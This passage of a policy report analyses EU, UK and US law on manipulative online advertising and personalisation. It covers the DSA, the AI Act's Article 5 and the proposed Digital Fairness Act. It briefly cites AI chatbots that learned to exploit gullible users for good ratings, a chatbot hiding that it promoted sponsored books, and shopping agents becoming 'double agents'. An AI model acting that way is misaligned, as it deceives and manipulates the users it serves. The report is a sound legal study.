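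Article 40 lets researchers apply for access to platforms' data. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a platform shows more betting adverts to people who watch videos about gambling addiction. The team applies to the regulator in the EU country where the platform is based. It must disclose its funding, be independent of commercial interests, show that it can keep the data secure and promise to publish its results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

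The European Commission did not adopt the detailed rules for this until 2 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, comes under a simpler rule that does not require a regulator's order.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million (PBS, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025). X was fined partly for selling "verified" blue ticks without properly checking who was buying them. The other two breaches concerned transparency. The Romanian regulator ANCOM explains that X's ad library was slow and left out essential information such as an advert's exact content, its topic and who had paid for it. X had also obstructed researchers who wanted its public data,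 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

X has since promised a faster library with better search, and free access to public data for eligible researchers. It will also stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting that data automatically. X has six months to make the changes, followed by an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published in July. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Musk is trying to overturn the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge. The Commission has said it will defend its decision, according to El Plural's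 *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026).

TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which include showing each advert in full, with its links (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). In April 2026, ÖIAT found none of the promised changes in place, though TikTok had up to a year from December 2025 to finish them. The consultancy KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information under the Digital Services Act, which led to 15 investigations. Only three of the investigations had ended, two with commitments and one with the fine for X.

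The yearly audits have been even weaker evidence of what users experience. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked the tools that let influencers declare paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some were less rigorous. Yet ÖIAT found the libraries of declared posts practically unusable, mainly because influencers rarely declare anything. Both findings can be correct, since a platform can provide the tool even if few influencers use it.

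In October 2026 the European Commission published the *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, by the consultancy AWO. According to its abstract, the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures stop their advertising systems from harming people. The abstract also says that AI could make the market's existing problems worse, and that even advertisers who want to behave ethically lack the information to decide where to spend their money.

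The 570-page study traces most of the harms to the market's dependence on personal data and discusses the dangers to teenagers, people with addictions and elections (Dachwitz, 2026, *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*). Dachwitz also reported that a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act, the EU's planned consumer law, appeared to include none of the study's proposals.

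A separate EU report on systemic risks had judged the platforms' safeguards generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. The October study concludes that the public still cannot tell whether the safeguards work, though it does not prove that they don't. The gaps in the ad libraries and the leniency of the audits make that conclusion more plausible.

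### Two proposals to measure influence

Britain considered broader oversight before the EU passed its law. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, recommended in its *Review of Online Targeting* (2020) that a regulator supervise how platforms target people. The regulator would have enforced a code of practice and could have required platforms to give independent researchers secure access to their data. The centre also wanted public archives of political adverts and of adverts for jobs, housing, credit and age-restricted products such as alcohol and gambling.

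Parliament adopted only part of this. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom strong powers to demand information from platforms, but it concentrates on illegal content, children's safety and fraudulent adverts. It did not create a general code on targeting or the archives. A separate law in 2025 allowed ministers to make rules on researchers' access to data. The centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

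In a 2021 report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues proposed that governments and companies jointly test whether recommender systems draw people towards harmful material, starting with terrorist and violent extremist content. They would use the kind of live test that companies already run on their own recommender systems. Such a test would measure an effect on people, which ad libraries and audits cannot do.

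Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data, and regulators can make a platform explain how it tests its algorithms, but the article does not expressly let either order a new experiment. Researchers can therefore study the tests a company chose to run, if they know what to ask for, but they probably cannot make it run one it has avoided.

Large platforms have enough users to detect very small effects. The 152,000 people needed to detect a half-point difference in opinion are about one in 300 users of a platform with 45 million. Getting that many people to answer questions is much harder, and would require nearly 30 million invitations at the response rate of the 2020 advert-removal experiment on Facebook. Mandatory experiments would work best for outcomes that companies already record, such as which accounts people follow, how long they stay or how much they lose at a casino.

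### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving researchers data, because Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through a university psychologist. The DSA's security checks would make a repeat less likely, and researchers can often run their analysis on the company's servers and take away only group totals. Companies can also add random noise to those totals so that nobody can identify an individual, but this distorts figures for small groups the most. An error of 50 people hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it could hide a serious problem among 100 vulnerable gamblers. For such groups, a few closely supervised researchers need to see more exact data.

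Companies also worry about trade secrets. They can reasonably object to publishing a ranking formula, since that would help competitors and spammers, but an experiment can measure how a feed affects people without revealing the formula. The DSA already lets platforms remove confidential details from their public risk and audit reports, as long as they send the Commission the complete versions.

CCIA Europe (2025), which represents technology companies, responded to the study's preliminary findings by urging the Commission to avoid unnecessary burdens on online advertising. Small platforms might struggle to run experiments for a regulator, but the largest already have the software and staff to test their products constantly. The EU caps their yearly supervision fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, or €25 million for a company that earns €50 billion. An extra experiment would also reduce engagement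 if the alternative feed were less absorbing, but only among the small share of users who received it.

Joint experiments would still depend on the company disclosing changes like the emergency ones Meta made to Facebook's ranking in 2020. A regulator could require the company to register the experimental plan in advance, log every change to the ranking and let an outside team check the raw results.

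## Legal bans on manipulative personalisation

Two EU laws forbid some manipulative personalisation. The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, and the AI Act applies to companies that supply or use AI systems. A third, the Digital Fairness Act, would apply to every business that sells to consumers in the EU. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments can still change it.

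An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, already covers many of the same practices by banning misleading and aggressive selling, online and offline. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a press release from the umbrella body for European consumer groups, describes the directive as a safety net that needs reworking. It cites a study published by the Commission in 2022, in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures people. The directive's general ban had evidently not stopped companies from using such designs.

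### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing or running an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission relied on this article when it fined X for its blue ticks.

The ban is narrow. It does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, and the directive covers most selling to consumers. The ban also binds only platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post or list for sale, so it does not cover a shop that sells its own goods or a budgeting app. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the DSA and the AI Act as "narrow by design".

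Article 26(3) also forbids platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, and Article 28(2) forbids them from showing profiled adverts to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Both bans apply even if the user consents. But a person's bank balance is not on the legal list of sensitive data, so a platform could still show someone a loan advert when their account is empty.

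Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In a provisional ruling in October 2025, an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice.

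### What a regulator must prove under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to prove every element in that ban's column.

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
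|---|---|---|
| System | A company supplied or used an AI system | The same |
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour |
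| Decision | People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Not a separate element |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

Suppose a budgeting app uses machine learning to predict which users will accept a payday loan, and it learns to show the advert on the day a user's balance reaches zero. The app's software is very probably an AI system under the Act. If a programmer had instead written the rule "show the advert when the balance is zero", it probably would not be, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The rule-based version could therefore do the same harm without being covered by the Act.

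The ban on manipulation does not fit this advert well. The user can see the advert, so it is not subliminal, and it is hard to call deceptive if it states the cost of the loan honestly. A regulator would have to argue that the timing alone was a manipulative technique.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits better, because an empty account can be part of a "specific economic situation". Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, even temporary conditions such as over-indebtedness may count. The guidelines give a similar example of software that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in dire financial trouble. However, they exclude states that anyone might experience, such as loneliness, so an advert timed to a teenager's low mood would have to qualify on the basis of age.

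The regulator must then show that the advert distorted people's behaviour rather than merely persuading them. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Evidence of intent, such as an internal message about catching people on their worst day, would help, but the regulator could also rely on the advert's effect. If the app had tested the advert's timing on a random sample of users, its records might show how many extra loans the timing produced.

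Harm is the hardest element to establish. Someone who borrows €300, pays a €45 fee and repays the loan on payday has made a poor bargain at worst. If they instead renew the loan every month for a year, they pay €540 in fees and still owe €300, which most people on a low income would call significant. The regulator can act before this happens if such harm is reasonably likely, but the Act does not specify how many borrowers must be at risk or how much money counts as significant.

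The loan advert could therefore be illegal, but proving it would require financial records that only the app and the lender hold. The shopping chatbot that promoted sponsored books would almost certainly be legal under Article 5 because, although it hid its purpose, ending up with a less suitable free e-book is not significant harm.

The Commission's guidelines read the word "purposefully" broadly, so it can cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone asking them to. They mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques because these earn good ratings from people. The chatbots in the simulations learned to exploit gullible users in this way.

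### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission gives two reasons: the 27 national versions of the old rules had diverged, and it can enforce consumer law itself only if that law applies directly. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the academic lawyers Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer because the law would also cover ordinary shops. They welcome much of the text, including a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This matters for feeds, where people spend time but may never buy anything.

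Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's clause-by-clause analysis, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), notes that the wording is nearly the same as the DSA's but without its exceptions, and that the ban applies to any business with a website or app. The ban does not require significant harm, so it could cover a chatbot that disparages every book except the sponsored one, even if that book is labelled as sponsored.

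An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and repeated requests to reconsider a refusal. The Commission could add to this list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to have the same power over the list's offline practices.

Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to businesses that are not platforms. The think tank CERRE had recommended this for minors in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), so that platforms and other traders would face the same rules.

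Article 13 would forbid personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Other customers would have less protection. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, EU anti-discrimination law already limits the use of characteristics such as race, sex and religion to set prices. That law does not stop a shop from charging someone more because their browsing suggests that they are in a hurry.

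Article 17 would require companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text. It now appears in both this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. The KIDS Act would set age restrictions and require safer design on platforms, AI chatbots and other services (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026).

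Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as a shopping agent. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, people would have to choose a level of control when they first use it. They could approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (such as those above a maximum price), or let the agent buy without asking, and they could change their choice at any time. A duty to give information is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents", in the words of the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on. The danger is real, because an agent with full control could buy the sponsored product without having to persuade anybody, and its owner might never see the alternatives.

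A separate enforcement reform would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that the reform was proposed on the same day. Goodwin had expected the Digital Fairness Act to enter into force by late 2027 at the earliest. Businesses would then have 12 months to comply.

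| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, Article 5 | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Any business selling to EU consumers |
| Manipulation | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate | Manipulative or deceptive techniques, if significant harm is likely | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate |
| Profiled adverts | None to known minors or using sensitive data | No specific rule | The same two bans, beyond platforms |
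| Vulnerable adults | No specific ban | No exploiting disability or a social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely | No harmful profiled prices |
| Control for users | An unprofiled feed on very large platforms | None | An off switch for features that encourage compulsive use |
| Maximum fine | 6% of turnover | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 6% of turnover |

### When a company "knows"

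The bans on profiling minors, and on harmful prices for minors and vulnerable people, apply only if the business knows "with reasonable certainty" whom it is dealing with. The phrase doesn't specify a percentage. A shoe shop clearly knows that a customer is under 18 if she has entered a date of birth that makes her 15, but probably doesn't if its software gives a 60% chance based on the music she likes.

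Articles 12 and 13 also state that businesses need not process extra personal data to find out a customer's age. This protects privacy, since shops don't have to collect everyone's identity documents, but it also gives them a reason not to ask. A shop that doesn't know its customers' ages can keep profiling 15-year-olds. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that the bans are narrower than the headlines suggested and that the proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act.

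The threshold is least useful against software that finds vulnerable people without labelling them. Suppose an airline's pricing model raises fares for people who search repeatedly for a same-evening flight, because they will pay almost anything. Some of them are travelling to see someone who is dying, but nobody at the airline knows that any particular customer is vulnerable, so Article 13 may not apply. Similarly, the bookmaker that sent offers to a problem gambler had classed him as a valuable customer rather than an addicted one.

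### The ban that Article 12 leaves out

In July 2025 the Commission was considering rules for personalised adverts and prices that target people's vulnerabilities, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The preferred option in the proposal's official impact assessment included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain this ban. The proposal's introduction still refers to a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

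Because of this omission, if the payday lender knew that a customer was in financial distress, nothing in Article 12 would stop it from using her profile to decide when to show her the advert, even though Article 13 could stop it from using the same profile to charge her a higher price.

The proposal's general rules might still cover the advert. Article 5(3) would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include anyone in a "misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgement. A court would judge a sales practice by its effect on these people, rather than on the average consumer, if the business could reasonably foresee that it would distort their behaviour. Member states could also keep stricter rules for financial services. But a regulator would have to argue each case from general principles, which is slower than enforcing a specific ban.

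Companies object even to this. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out CCIA Europe's view that the wider definition is vague and could force services to monitor users for addiction or money troubles. In medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Austria's online advertising association similarly argues that recognising someone's emotional state in real time would require data that privacy law protects.

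The privacy argument is strong against requiring companies to detect distress, but much weaker against banning them from exploiting it. The budgeting app already has the customer's balance, and to obey a ban it would only have to stop using that balance to time loan adverts. Software that has learned to recognise distress indirectly is again the difficult case, because a company cannot check whether its adverts reach vulnerable people without some measure of who is vulnerable. It could run that check on a small sample of volunteers. The 2005 directive already includes a duty to foresee harm to vulnerable groups.

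Consumer groups wanted more, and BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for a ban on all personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026) calls the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves people unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data. A ban on exploiting distress would be easier to enforce if fewer companies could buy data showing who is distressed.

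### Bans, off switches and defaults

A law can limit a harmful design by forbidding it, by giving people a way to turn it off, or by keeping it off until they turn it on. Suppose a million people use a video app and one in ten changes the autoplay setting. Everyone is free to change it, but because most people keep the default, 900,000 have autoplay if it starts on and 100,000 have it if it starts off.

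The Commission chose to let users turn addictive features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that it had considered requiring companies to keep such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds this hard to accept and fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to click away. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. People who answer such consultations are hardly typical, but the Commission's worry about business models suggests that it, too, expected many users to leave the features off if that were the default.

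Off switches do the least for the people who could be harmed most. The problem gambler, for example, would have been unlikely to look for a setting that made betting less absorbing. An off switch can also come too late, as the experiment on X's feed suggested.

Changing the default would help more, but companies would have a strong incentive to talk people out of it. An app could ask the user every evening to turn on autoplay until they gave in. Defaults therefore need a ban on pestering, which the proposal includes in its list of dark patterns. BEUC also wants apps and websites to stop personalising content by default, which would reduce the influence of profiles that people have never thought about. However, many people like personalised recommendations, and some of them would never find the setting to turn them back on.

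Bans protect people without requiring them to do anything, but they have to define what they forbid. CCIA Europe warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. An exception for security messages would solve that problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use might as well apply to books and television (ITIF, 2026). This would be a good argument against banning autoplay but a poor one against requiring an off switch, because people may want to turn autoplay off even if they aren't addicted.

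Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether companies could use the off switch as a legal defence. A feature could be manipulative enough to break Article 10 even though Article 17 allows it with a switch, and the proposal should make clear that the switch doesn't excuse it.

Retailers' associations would prefer the EU to enforce its existing laws and add new rules only to fill gaps, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Few DSA investigations have ended, which supports their call for better enforcement. But enforcing the DSA better would not help people using a budgeting app that it doesn't cover.

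The financial harm to consumers is uncertain. The Commission estimates that its proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers a year, including the value of their time. BEUC puts the existing financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more, about €18 per person in the EU. Both figures cover everything from subscription traps to fake discounts, so it is hard to tell from them how much harm personalisation does.

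### The United States and Britain

American federal law does not ban manipulation as such, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

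An honest loan advert shown at a bad moment would be hard to challenge on these grounds, because it misleads nobody and the customer can decline the loan. A separate consumer finance law comes closer to covering it, because it forbids "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their own interests. The federal agency enforcing that law has cut back sharply since 2025, though state attorneys general can also bring cases.

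Some states have gone further. California's privacy law does not count agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent. New York requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The New York rule requires only disclosure, so a shop can still use the data to charge a customer more.

Britain kept the EU's rules on unfair selling after Brexit and has since rewritten them. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. British law already has something like the wider definition the Commission proposes. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article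 5.

British data protection law also gives people an absolute right to stop companies from using their data for direct marketing. The campaigner Tanya O'Carroll sued Meta on this basis, and in March 2025 Meta settled by agreeing to stop showing her targeted adverts. It later offered British users a paid subscription without adverts, so most people who want to avoid personalised adverts on Facebook now have to pay.

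For the payday loan, financial regulation matters more than any of this. The Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, so they must consider whom their marketing reaches. It has also capped the price of payday loans since 2015, so someone who borrows £300 can't be charged more than another £300 in interest and fees. The cap protects borrowers whether or not anyone can prove that the advert manipulated them.
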